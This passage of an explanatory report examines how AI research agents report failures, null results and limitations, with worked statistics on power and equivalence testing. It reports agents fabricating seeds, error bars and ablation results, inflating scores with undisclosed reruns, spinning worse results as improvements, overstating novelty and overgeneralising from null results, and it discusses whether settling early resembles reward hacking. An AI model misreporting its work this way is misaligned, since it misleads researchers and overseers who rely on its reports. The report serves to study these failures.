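| Mean rating (0–10 scale) | 3.23 | 5.00 |
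| Papers rated 6 or higher | 11.4% | 1.8% |

The automated reviewer gave higher scores on average but gave fewer papers a passing score of 6, so its ratings clustered in the middle of the scale. The human figure of 11.4% is also less reliable than it looks, because it represents 16 papers, 14 of which had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, two had an average of 6.

The difference between 3.23 and 5.00 could come from access to the run record, the choice of reviewer, or both. The automated score is weak evidence that FARS reports failures well, because in ResearchArena the same reviewer rewarded negative results that looked honest and did not check the experiments behind them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which other AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that agents had entirely fabricated without running any experiments.

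Tang and colleagues do not give the share of the 166 papers that reported negative results. The closest figure they give is that 18.1% of the reviews (51) praised a detailed analysis of errors or failures, which they attribute to the decision to publish negative and null results. This figure can't substitute for the share of negative papers, because a paper about a successful method can also contain a good analysis of the cases it gets wrong, and several reviews can praise the same paper.

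Reviewers praised at least one FARS paper for its clear evidence against its hypothesis. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* studies attention sorting, a technique that reorders the documents in a language model's input according to how much attention the model pays to each. Repeating the sort improves results, and the paper tested whether correcting the model's bias towards certain positions would explain the gains, but found that it did not. The paper received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, which put it among the higher-rated FARS papers.

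The instructions probably helped, because they required reviewers to treat the rigorous refutation of a well-motivated hypothesis as a full contribution. Conference reviewers often have no such instruction. The ratings show that people can value an AI system's negative result when told to, but not how such papers would be rated elsewhere.

The reviewers also found signs that the rule on failures did not always work. A system can have a policy of publishing failures and still leave a bad run out of a particular paper. Reviewers described a problem with the experimental design in 64 of the 282 reviews. This category includes unfair comparisons, cherry-picked seeds, hypotheses formed after the results and the suppression of unfavourable runs. Tang and colleagues do not say how many of the 64 involved suppression. Reviewers noted overinterpretation of results in 17.7% of reviews.

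### Why every started project has to count

Even if someone counted the negative papers in the FARS collection, their share would mean little without the number of projects started. For example, two hypothetical systems might each start 100 projects.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 100 | 100 |
| Crashed before testing the hypothesis | 20 | 20 |
| Hypothesis supported | 30 | 60 |
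| Hypothesis not supported | 50 | 20 |
| Papers reporting support | 30 | 60 |
| Papers reporting a negative result | 10 | 20 |
| Negative share of papers | 25% | 25% |
| Share of failed hypotheses reported | 20% | 100% |

System A left 40 of its 50 failures out of its papers, while System B reported all of its own. A reader who saw only the papers would think the two systems were equally thorough in reporting failures.

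The relationship can be written as a formula. Let $f$ be the share of properly tested hypotheses that fail, $r_-$ the chance that a failed hypothesis leads to a paper reporting the failure, and $r_+$ the chance that a supported hypothesis leads to a paper. If the papers report their outcomes correctly, the negative share $q$ is

$$q = \frac{f\,r_-}{f\,r_- + (1-f)\,r_+}$$

Readers can calculate only $q$, the share of papers that report a failed hypothesis, from the papers themselves. System A's hypotheses fail in 62.5% of its projects ($f = 0.625$), and it writes up 20% of those failures ($r_- = 0.2$). System B's fail in 25% of its projects ($f = 0.25$), and it writes up all of them ($r_- = 1$). If both systems also write up every successful project, $q$ is 0.25 for each. Candour is measured by $r_-$, and calculating it requires examining the projects that did not become papers.

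A system's choice of hypotheses also affects $q$. A system that tests only hypotheses that are almost certainly true will have few failures to report, while one that tests unlikely hypotheses, or tests good ideas with buggy code, will have many. The share of negative papers therefore can't prove whether a system reports its failures honestly or conceals them.

Crashed projects should be counted separately from failed hypotheses, since they can be a large part of the total. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist in which coding errors stopped five of twelve proposed experiments. The other seven became manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. Counting the five crashes as negative results would make the system's ideas look worse than they were, and omitting them would make the system look more reliable than it was.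 Ideas that a system drops before running any experiment shouldn't be counted as failed hypotheses either, because they haven't been tested.

It is unclear how many projects FARS started. Tang and colleagues state that every accepted proposal leads to a paper, so the number of papers should be close to the number of projects. But the papers' labels go up to at least FA0328, nearly twice the number of papers. The labels may count rejected proposals, or the numbering may have gaps for some other reason. The public files include proposals with success criteria, so someone could compare each criterion with the final abstract and count how many failures the papers report. A complete list of the projects FARS started would be just as important.

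### Five runs, all reported

Ko Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) avoids most of this problem by reporting every run. An agent using OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol chose a question, did the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. Its instructions were to submit negative results and failures as they were. Before the main series, Fujimura registered a plan to report every run that started, and not to exclude or repeat any after seeing the result. All five runs that started produced papers.

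Fujimura classifies two of the five main results as negative or null. The papers apply machine learning to satellite images and weather forecasts, which are slightly outside the usual topics of AI research systems. In one of the two negative or null results, certain corrections did not consistently improve the detection of one-year changes in tree cover from satellite data. The other result did not establish that embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise satellite data for a place, help match wetlands with similar water conditions.

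The wetlands paper nearly reported a positive result. The agent had planned control experiments with embeddings shuffled so that they no longer matched the right places, and had written a rule for deciding whether the real embeddings passed. The shuffled embeddings changed the results about as much as the real ones, but the first abstract presented the gain from the real embeddings without applying the rule. An AI reviewer with access to the run record caught this, and the agent rewrote the conclusion. Based on the first drafts, probably only one paper in five would have counted as negative, instead of two.

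A paper with a positive result had a milder version of the same problem. It tested whether a way of allocating training examples would help find small wetlands. The first abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The agent added those conditions after the review. Nobody checked the final versions against the records, so it is unknown whether the revisions introduced new problems.

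The count depends on what qualifies as a negative result. Another paper found that returning to the same locations each year gave better estimates of change in crop diversity than choosing new locations, but predicting no change was more accurate than either. Fujimura doesn't count this among the two negative or null results because one sampling method clearly outperformed the other. A reader who cared about beating the simplest baseline might count it and get three out of five.

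Two out of five is a very rough estimate with so few runs, and the exact 95% confidence interval is 5% to 85%. The share also depends on a change of plan. Fujimura originally intended to count five runs after a pilot. After seeing the results of three of them, Fujimura decided to count the pilot too, because its setup was identical, and cancelled the last planned run. The pilot, the tree-cover study, was one of the two negative results, so the original plan would have given one or two out of five, depending on the cancelled run. The paper discloses this deviation, along with 13 earlier development runs that it excludes from the count because the instructions kept changing between them.

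Two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, also scored the final papers without seeing the run records. On a ten-point scale, Gemini rated the two negative papers 0.7 points lower on average than the others, and Muse Wonder rated them 0.6 points lower. The sample is too small to show a bias against negative results, and the negative papers may have been weaker. But if Fujimura had published only the three papers that Gemini rated highest, readers would have seen no negative results.

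## What a null result shows, and when AI-written papers read too much into it

A paper can openly report that its hypothesis failed and still draw the wrong conclusion from the failure. The usual mistake is to treat a null result, in which the experiment detected no difference, as proof that no difference exists. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) reports this mistake in 68% of 552 AI-written abstracts with null results.

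### From "no significant difference" to "no effect"

A difference between two methods is statistically significant at the usual level if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Many papers go straight from "we found no significant difference" to "the method has no effect". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The experiment found no significant difference.
2. The test was fair: the code implemented the idea, and the data left room for it to help.
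3. If the method made a difference large enough to matter, an experiment of this size would very probably have detected it.
4. The versions, models and datasets in the experiment represent the ones in the conclusion.

Even with all four, a paper can conclude only that the method probably makes no difference large enough to matter in cases like those tested, and no finite experiment can rule out a gain as small as 0.001 points.

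A test can be unfair because the problem the method is supposed to fix barely occurs in the data. In one of the five studies in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the adjustment being tested had little to correct, so the null result was largely predictable.

Faulty code can also make a good idea look useless. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an experiment in which agents had to find a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. One agent, running on Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the published paper in its training data and tried to implement the technique. It gave up after several negative experiments, even though this was the technique whose gains it was supposed to match.

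Careful wording can avoid overstating what a null result shows. After an AI reviewer objected to the wetlands study in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the agent wrote that a gain from the satellite embeddings "was not established". The control experiments did not support the much stronger claim that the embeddings do not help.

### Power

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%, which still means missing one real effect in five. To compare two means at the usual 5% threshold, the number of runs needed per method is approximately

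$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. An observed difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For it to be significant 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The 2 at the front is there because both means are uncertain.

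Detecting an effect of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per method. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs, so detecting half a standard deviation takes about 63 (not 64, because the constant is 15.7 before rounding).

In the pruning project, the standard deviation on product reviews was about 0.9 points and the plan called for a gain of one point, so reaching 80% power would have taken about 13 seeds per condition. With five seeds, the power was about 34%, which means the experiment would have missed a true one-point gain about two times in three.

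With three seeds per method, a test has only 16% power to detect a true effect of one standard deviation, so a null result is weak evidence that the method has no effect. Suppose a reader thinks that no effect and an effect of one standard deviation are equally likely. The test comes out non-significant 95% of the time if there is no effect and 84% of the time if there is one, so a null result raises the probability of no effect from 50% to just 53%. With 80% power, it would raise it to 83%.

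Agents that try many ideas quickly can run into this problem repeatedly. Suppose an agent tests six approaches with three seeds per method, and each approach has a true benefit of one standard deviation. If the tests are independent, there is about a 35% chance that none will be significant. The agent could then truthfully write that it tried six approaches and found no significant benefit from any of them.

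Power is mainly useful for planning an experiment. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to what they show, and even a small experiment can be informative. The film-review experiment in the pruning project had only five seeds per condition, but its results still made a one-point gain look unlikely.

### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test can support the claim that two methods perform about equally well. Before seeing the results, the researcher picks a margin, below which a difference is too small to matter. Two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate, then check whether the data rule out a true difference as large as the margin in either direction. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

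Suppose the margin is 0.5 points, the observed difference is 0.1 and the standard deviation between runs is 1. The conclusion depends on the number of seeds:

| Seeds per method | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference (5% level)? | Difference smaller than 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | −1.6 to 1.8 | No | Unresolved |
| 10 | 0.45 | −0.7 to 0.9 | No | Unresolved |
| 50 | 0.20 | −0.2 to 0.4 | No | Yes |
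| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes | Yes |

A paper could describe any of the first three rows as "no significant difference". With three seeds, the result is inconclusive, because the new method could be more than a point better or worse. With fifty, the result rules out a difference large enough to matter. With a thousand, the difference is real but too small to matter.

If the two methods were truly identical, an experiment with fifty seeds per method would pass the equivalence test only about 60% of the time, because the observed difference would sometimes be too far from zero. Reaching 80% would take about 69 seeds per method, slightly more than the 63 needed to detect a real difference of half a point. Researchers who can't run enough seeds to detect a small effect therefore usually can't rule one out either, and the accurate conclusion is that the question is unresolved.

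The equivalence margin has to be set in the plan, because an agent that chose it after seeing the results could set it at two points and declare the three-seed result equivalent. Even with a margin set in advance, fifty seeds on one dataset might show convincingly that a method makes no difference there, but they would not show whether it makes a difference on other datasets.

### The shadow evaluations

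Kirgis and colleagues give the most detailed account of AI agents reading too much into null results. In their experiments, which use a method they call shadow evaluation, an agent tries to answer the main research question of a paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the result as if reviewing for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

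They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, which they call the Personas paper, studied whether changes to a language model's weights could isolate and control its personality traits, and whether those traits affect behaviour that the training did not target.

The second was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that detected this without labels for the new data and used something specific to how these models work.

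Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, open-source software that let the model use tools and delegate work to subagents. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 in model credits, separate funds for GPUs, and access to AI reviewers. People patched a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did not steer the research.

The original authors rejected both papers:

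| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents' main problems began when they tested their hypotheses, not with the engineering or the initial ideas. The agents debugged their GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the original authors found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

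The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline but kept to that decision and wrote a paper with two negative claims. One was that no alarm can detect a change in the relationship between inputs and labels if the inputs look the same. This is simple to prove, because without labels the new data have the same distribution as the old, so no alarm can tell them apart.

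The other claim was that alarms based on the model's internal workings do no better than alarms that work with any model. That has no such proof, and the agent had tried only six internal signals. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the leap from those failures to a general conclusion "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". In Nguyen's experience, these particular signals don't work, so the individual null results may be correct. But more seeds would not have justified the general conclusion, because those six signals can't represent every signal that someone might extract from the model.

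The agent had received the same criticism in its final AI review before it submitted: "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

The data were also narrow, because the agent mostly created artificial shifts in real tables and used naturally shifted data only in some final experiments. The paper also proposed a simple alarm, which scored 0.76 on artificial shifts and 0.60 on natural ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since this positive result weakened so much on naturally shifted data, there is little reason to assume that the null results would carry over unchanged.

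In the Personas run, the agent hoped to show that traits spread to behaviour outside the training, but it dropped this claim after one early test gave a null result. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, thought the test failed to produce the harmful behaviour the agent was looking for largely because the training datasets were small and homemade. Such behaviour is hard to elicit even in good conditions, and the test may have been too weak to produce it.

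The agent's AI reviewer had a different objection, writing that it was "close to definitional" to train a model on a benign tone and then find no harmful actions, so the null result was almost guaranteed. Africa did find one negative result potentially interesting. Training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, which was surprising because narrow training on harmful answers can have that effect.

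Kirgis and colleagues describe the experiments in both runs as underpowered but do not calculate their power. One AI reviewer criticized results based on "n=1 cells", or single observations.

### Less cherry-picking than people expected

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Of the eleven who answered one question, seven thought the agents would p-hack (try different analyses until one gives a significant result) or cherry-pick results, and four expected them to misreport an experiment.

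The logs showed that the agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The Personas agent compared its method with a rival under equal training budgets, and the comparison overturned its headline claim. When a replication in the TabPFN run seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agents caught every case before the final draft.

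Ten of the twelve collaborators correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not, a category that included underpowered experiments. The agents reported their findings honestly enough but had not done the work needed to support their negative conclusions. Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper the lowest possible overall score but called its honesty "commendable".

Adding caveats did not solve the problem. The agents' own review process ran for about fifteen rounds, and the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications, which made individual sentences more accurate, but Africa found the Personas paper so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. The TabPFN paper described its limitations at length but still listed the unsupported general claim among its main contributions.

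### Honest reporting or a cheap way to finish

Some collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets credit without properly doing the task. A negative paper can be an easy way to finish because a few failed tests seem to supply its conclusion, while a positive paper needs a working method. Kirgis and colleagues did not count settling early as reward hacking, because their definition required the agent to deceive the reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result.

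The suspicion is understandable given how the agents used their time and money. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again.

But the agents also did a good deal of work that they could have skipped. The Personas agent repeated its negative finding on several sizes of the Qwen language model and on Llama 3, and it used the extension for a nine-hour test of a new method, which also failed. The agents may have left credits unspent more because they misjudged time than because they were trying to finish early. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents underestimate how much they can do in a few hours because they learn from text by people, who work far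 more slowly.

The instructions also pushed the agents towards some conclusion, because they had to produce a paper and could not abstain. Once every approach had failed, a negative-results paper was the natural outcome. Concluding that six signals did not work and that the question remains open would have been just as honest and better supported, but it would have made a weak conference paper.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts and differ mainly over what counts as cheating. On the evidence so far, the agents reported their data honestly but overstated how much it proved. It is much harder to tell from two runs whether they were also looking for an easy way to finish the task. One way to test this would be to repeat the task, letting agents submit an "unresolved" verdict and accepting a claim of no effect only if it passed an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. If agents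 still claimed to have settled the question when they could just as easily leave it open, the requirement to write a paper could not fully explain those claims.

### A second model, and the limits of two papers

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time and credits. This agent did better. It registered its hypotheses, reported a negative result and found a dataset with a real shift, but its experiments were still underpowered. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly by moving between hypotheses, and had little left to scale up the one it chose. At least in this run, bad budgeting explains the weak evidence better than underspending does.

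The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, behaved differently in InnovationEval, where the goal was to beat a baseline's score. Owen and Bye report that it was one of the agents that inflated their results with near-identical reruns, and that its write-up did not mention the reruns. The two tasks differ in many ways, but an agent that reports failure honestly when answering a question may not do so when trying to raise a score.

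The software around the model may also matter. Cong Lu, who helped create The AI Scientist, argued in a *Nature* news story, republished in Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), that more restrictive software would easily have fixed some of the failures. This is plausible for missed time limits and overlong papers. Software could also prevent an agent from dropping a hypothesis until the agent had run a set number of seeds on several datasets. It is less clear how software would stop an agent from generalising too far from the results. The Codex run shows that the failures were not peculiar to OpenClaw, but Codex's software was not especially restrictive either.

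The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, they had already answered the same questions in their own way, and some were coauthors of the evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the project, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for their views on whether AI will soon automate AI research, and that this could have influenced the study. They want people who disagree with them to join the core team for future evaluations. These biases could have lowered the scores, but they matter less for the overgeneralisation, because the agent's own AI reviewer also caught it.

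Two papers are also far too few to show how often AI agents report failures honestly. In *Into the Unknown*, 68 of the 135 submissions claimed that the agent had completed work it had not, and 85 gave numbers that contradicted the evidence. Models stronger than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol have come out since the shadow evaluations, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on a larger set of papers.

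## Limitations sections and the strength of claims

Many machine learning papers have a limitations section that describes the study's weaknesses. This section helps readers only if the claims in the rest of the paper reflect those weaknesses. The TabPFN agent admitted its study's limitations but still overstated its conclusion.

### What counts as overclaiming

Overclaiming means stating a conclusion more strongly or more broadly than the evidence allows. Suppose a new text classification method scored one point higher than the baseline in a single run on one dataset. Claiming that the method improves accuracy on that dataset would be too strong, because another run might reverse the difference, and claiming that it improves text classifiers would also be too broad. An author could also credit the gain to an untested cause, or call the method the first of its kind without searching the literature.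 Every number in such a paper could be correct, so checking them against the logs would not catch the problem.

### A test for limitation statements

A useful limitation statement names a threat to the study, identifies the conclusion that it weakens, and gives some idea of how much. The invented pruning project can show what fails this test. A generic caveat might read:

> Our study has some limitations. We used a small number of datasets, and our findings may not generalise. Future work could explore larger models.

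A limitation statement can be so general that it would fit almost any machine learning paper. *BAGELS* (2025), a benchmark for software that extracts and writes limitation statements, treats "bias", "dataset" and "generalizability" as so common in limitations sections that they should not affect a statement's score.

The next caveat is much better, but the abstract contradicts it:

> We trained only one small model, so we do not know whether pruning helps larger ones.

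The bad abstract for this project claimed that the gains increase with model size and advised practitioners to prune by default. Someone who reads only the abstract will draw the wrong conclusion, and the authors can prevent that only by changing it.

A caveat can also remove the main claim:

> Our 1.5-point gain comes from comparing the best of five pruned runs with the average ordinary run. Scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so this comparison would show a gain of about one point even if pruning did nothing. Comparing averages gives a gain of 0.3 points.

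The one-point figure follows from the highest of five random draws from a normal distribution, which averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. This statement easily passes the test, but it doesn't belong in a limitations section. It invalidates the entire headline result, so the paper needs a different abstract and probably a different title.

The size of a limitation's effect is usually the hardest part to state. Sometimes authors can give only its direction, for example that tuning the new method more carefully than the baseline probably inflated the gain. In interviews about limitations for *REAL ML* (2022), one machine learning researcher recalled colleagues who wanted a "Richter scale" of severity to know which limitations to mention first.

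Counting limitations sections won't reveal much. *What Limits Us?* (2026) analysed 16,067 papers published at ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on language processing, after both made the section mandatory. Only 95 papers lacked one, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere.

### The 2024 AI Scientist's positive wording

"Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", a paper that Lu and colleagues chose as a case study of their system, The AI Scientist, reported a worse score as a "3.3% improvement". The paper is about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The AI Scientist split the model into one branch for overall shape and another for local detail, then used KL divergence, where lower is better, to measure how much the generated points differed from the real ones.

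On a dataset shaped like a dinosaur, the divergence fell from 0.989 to 0.862, which the system correctly described as a 12.8% reduction. On a dataset of two crescents, the divergence rose by 3.3%. The system reported the size of this change correctly but wrongly called it an improvement. "About the same" might also have been a fair description of such a small change.

Lu and colleagues noted this positive spin but also credited the system with being "often up-front" about drawbacks, because it disclosed that the new method needed more computing time. The added computing time is a real limitation, but it is unrelated to whether the method works for the stated reason.

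More seriously, the code used only two of the four outputs from a layer meant to enlarge the input for the local-detail branch, so the branch's input was no larger than the original. Lu and colleagues suspected that any benefit came from having two specialised subnetworks, not from separating overall shape and local detail. The system had presented an untested explanation as a finding, and the caveat about cost gave readers no reason to doubt it.

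### Four attempted projects

Trehan and Chopra give a fuller account of overclaiming in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which covers four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine learning paper. Three of the four attempts failed. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, plans and evaluation, while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text.

| Project | Idea | What happened |
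|---|---|---|
| Coordination between agents | Let agents adapt their signals to unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | Two runs produced simplified placeholder code |
| Planning under uncertainty | Combine tree search with a learned model of a random environment | The agent dropped the tree search. The new method and the baseline both had a failure rate of zero in a very easy game |
| Learning from perception | Train a model of an environment to match a vision-language model's view of it, instead of raw pixels | The baseline scored 95% below established results, and the program had used dummy rewards |
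| Jailbreak detection | Detect attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety training by how much its answers vary | The method failed, and the agents wrote a paper about the failure |

The first three are not negative results, because none of the experiments properly tested its idea. The agents still tended to report success. Trehan and Chopra traced part of the problem to the evaluation, which relied on the coding agent's summary files instead of the raw logs. An optimistic summary at one stage therefore became the evidence for the next.

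The evaluation agent sometimes caught problems. It rated the perception project's implementation as poor and pointed out that the planning project's name no longer described its algorithm. But it did not flag degenerate outputs in the jailbreak project until a person intervened.

Claude Code also exaggerated the novelty of the papers it wrote, describing the work as "the first ever paper" in its area or as a seminal contribution regardless of what the experiments found. Experiments can't support such claims, because novelty depends on what other people have published.

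The jailbreak project tried to detect jailbreak prompts using semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a chatbot's answers varies when someone repeats the same prompt. The agents expected jailbreak prompts to produce a mix of refusals and harmful answers. But the method missed 85–98% of these prompts and did worse than simpler detectors. Chatbots with strong safety training often refused in nearly identical words, and the detector classified prompts with such consistent answers as harmless.

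After the first test failed, one agent rewrote the project's hypotheses to investigate the failure. The paper could have presented the failure as predicted, but its abstract gives the original hypothesis and reports that the method did not work.

The first automated draft emphasised the positives and played down substantial limitations. People had to identify the degenerate outputs and the lack of statistical significance, and they made sure the limitations section covered both. Trehan and Chopra edited the paper with Claude Code in two rounds, the second specifically to temper overoptimistic claims.

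The paper was one of 48 that the Agents4Science conference accepted from about 250 valid submissions. Its AI involvement checklist rated the writing as at least 95% AI and described the human role as a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing. The 95% figure may be accurate as a share of the text, but humans made the changes that brought the claims into line with the evidence. The accepted paper is therefore weak evidence that the system could have reported its limitations honestly by itself.

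Some overgeneralisation arguably remained after the editing. The abstract limits its conclusion to the tested variant of semantic entropy, but the title refers to black-box jailbreak detection in general. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers criticised the narrow scope. The third AI reviewer gave the paper the top score and found no significant weaknesses.

Trehan and Chopra state their limitations specifically, though their title is less cautious. They studied four ideas and identified problems by observation, without counting them, so they can't say how common each problem is. The models also date from 2025.

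### The Jr. AI Scientist audit

An audit can go further by comparing the claims with the code and results. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, did this for three unedited papers written by their system, Jr. AI Scientist. Like a new research student, the system starts with one published paper and its code, looks for an improvement, and writes a paper once it finds one. Two of the starting papers were about recognising images that belong to none of the classes a model knows, and the third was about detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data.

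The system had generated 18 papers, six from each of three starting papers. One of the researchers chose the best of each six after examining the text, results and code, so the audit probably understates how many problems the typical paper had. The researchers had written two of the starting papers, which made them well placed to spot mistakes.

They found no references to non-existent works and no methods that leaked test data. They did find irrelevant citations, unclear descriptions of methods, misread figures and accounts of additional experiments that never took place. Their margin notes give details:

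| In the manuscript | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| The new method "dramatically" changed the distribution of scores | The difference was not dramatic and was hard to see in the figure |
| The method used multi-scale analysis, which also appears in the title | The code existed, but the experiment did not use it |
| Removing a "spatial correlation" step made no difference, suggesting that other steps already did its job | The step was never active, so the agent had compared the program with itself |
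| Results were averages over three seeds, with significance tests and 95% confidence intervals | The experiment ran once |

The first row is ordinary overclaiming. The spatial correlation example is more worrying because the agent gave a plausible scientific explanation for a comparison that contained no information. The last row shows fabrication. For one set of images, the agent reported a gain with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 3.1 points, which a single run can't produce. The manuscript included both seeds and error bars, so checking that they were there would not have revealed the fabrication.

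Other exaggerations are visible in the manuscripts. The abstract of one image paper described a component called class-conditional scaling as "particularly crucial". In the paper's own results, switching it off changed the main score from 91.89% to 91.87% and left the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted unchanged at 29.75%. The agent also wrote that the method improved results consistently on all datasets, although the main score on one of them fell from 93.1% to 91.5%.

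That paper had a short paragraph on limitations, which mentioned difficulty with texture images and the amount of compute some calculations needed. It did not mention that the experiment had used only a subset of the data, which affects the uncertainty of every result.

The researchers' instructions make it hard to know what the agent would have written by default. The researchers told it to report negative or inconclusive results accurately, but also not to include a limitations section. In the prompt for generating feedback, they asked for more compelling ways to present claims "instead of flagging claims as overstated", though the prompt included a sample report that flagged one as overstated.

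Another limitation was that the system could make up to 50 attempts to improve a method and stopped once one beat the baseline. If every version were only as good as the baseline and luck decided the scores, each attempt would have about a 50% chance of scoring higher, and at least one of five independent attempts would beat the baseline about 97% of the time. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the system's successes may have been due to chance. A paper from such a system should at least report how many versions the system tried.

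### Why a caveat does not repair a study

When a reviewer objects that an experiment is too small, an agent can enlarge it, narrow the claim, or add a caveat and leave the claim alone. Only enlarging the experiment provides new evidence. In the pruning project, running thirteen seeds per condition instead of five would reduce the uncertainty about the gain on product reviews from about ±1.3 points to about ±0.7, while admitting that five seeds are too few would not reduce it.

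Narrowing the claim can make the paper accurate, which is often enough, even though it does not improve the study. When a paper adds a caveat but leaves the claim unchanged, readers have to decide which to believe. The agents in the shadow evaluations often responded to criticism in this way.

Some experiments can't support even a narrow version of the intended claim. In Trehan and Chopra's planning project, both methods had a failure rate of zero, so the results could not show which was safer. The agents needed a harder game, because changing the wording of the paper could not fix this.

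Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent revised the text after the experiments were over, so when an AI reviewer asked for more thorough ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, the agent often invented them. The paper's review score then went up. Miyai and colleagues told the agent not to invent data and gave it clearer, more detailed summaries of the real results. The summaries were particularly important because the agent still tended to invent data when it had the instruction but too little information. Neither measure completely stopped the fabrication.

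Their revision prompt also told the agent that if the existing data could not meet a request, it should first try to present the missing work as a strength or a deliberate choice, and admit that the request was beyond the study's scope only as a last resort. An agent could follow this advice without inventing anything and still mislead readers about why an experiment was missing.

### Grading a paper that admits its weaknesses

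Suppose two papers report the same one-point gain from a single run, but only one discloses the number of runs. A reviewer who sees only the manuscripts may mark down that paper and overlook the same weakness in the other. The paper with the disclosure should rank higher, because the studies are equally weak and it is more useful to readers.

Some human authors worry that disclosing too many limitations will count against their papers. One researcher interviewed for *REAL ML* disclosed only a few to avoid giving reviewers "fuel" to "trash their paper". Another usually included three or four, partly for practical reasons and partly to avoid admitting too many.

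The reviews of Jr. AI Scientist's papers show how the problem can arise with AI authors. Agents4Science rejected papers from an earlier version of the system, including one on the same image task as the later paper with the invented seeds. Two of the three AI reviewers criticised its single runs and missing error bars. The false statistics in the later paper would have met that objection. There is no evidence that the earlier reviews caused the invention, but a reviewer without the run record could easily have preferred the later paper.

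The image paper that Miyai and colleagues selected for its quality scored 6 from DeepReviewer, an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript. Papers from the same starting point scored higher, at 6.25 and 6.50, but contained more made-up numbers and claims. Overclaiming can raise AI reviewers' scores even without new results, according to research summarised in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026).

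However, AI graders do not always give low scores when they identify weaknesses. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared AI and human assessments of research articles. In several cases where people gave low scores, the AI reviews also mentioned limitations in significance and methods, but their tone was more positive and their scores were not low. The study suggests that language models may rely heavily on what an article says about its own limits. If so, authors may lose few marks for disclosing a limitation, but may avoid even that loss by omitting it.

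ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language-processing conferences, acknowledges that authors may fear rejection if they are completely honest. It replies that the outcome may be worse if reviewers discover a limitation that the authors did not mention. How good this argument is depends on how often reviewers make such discoveries. Suppose a weakness costs $d$ points when reviewers know about it, they discover a hidden weakness with probability $p$, and they deduct another $c$ points for hiding it. Disclosure costs $d$, while hiding costs $p(d+c)$ on average, so disclosure gives the better score only if

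$$c > \frac{d(1-p)}{p}$$

If a weakness lowers a paper's score by one point and reviewers discover one hidden weakness in ten, the extra penalty for hiding it must exceed nine points to make disclosure the better strategy. That is almost all of a ten-point scale. If reviewers discover three in four, an extra penalty of just over a third of a point is enough. Giving reviewers the run record therefore helps them catch individual faults and also makes honesty a better strategy.

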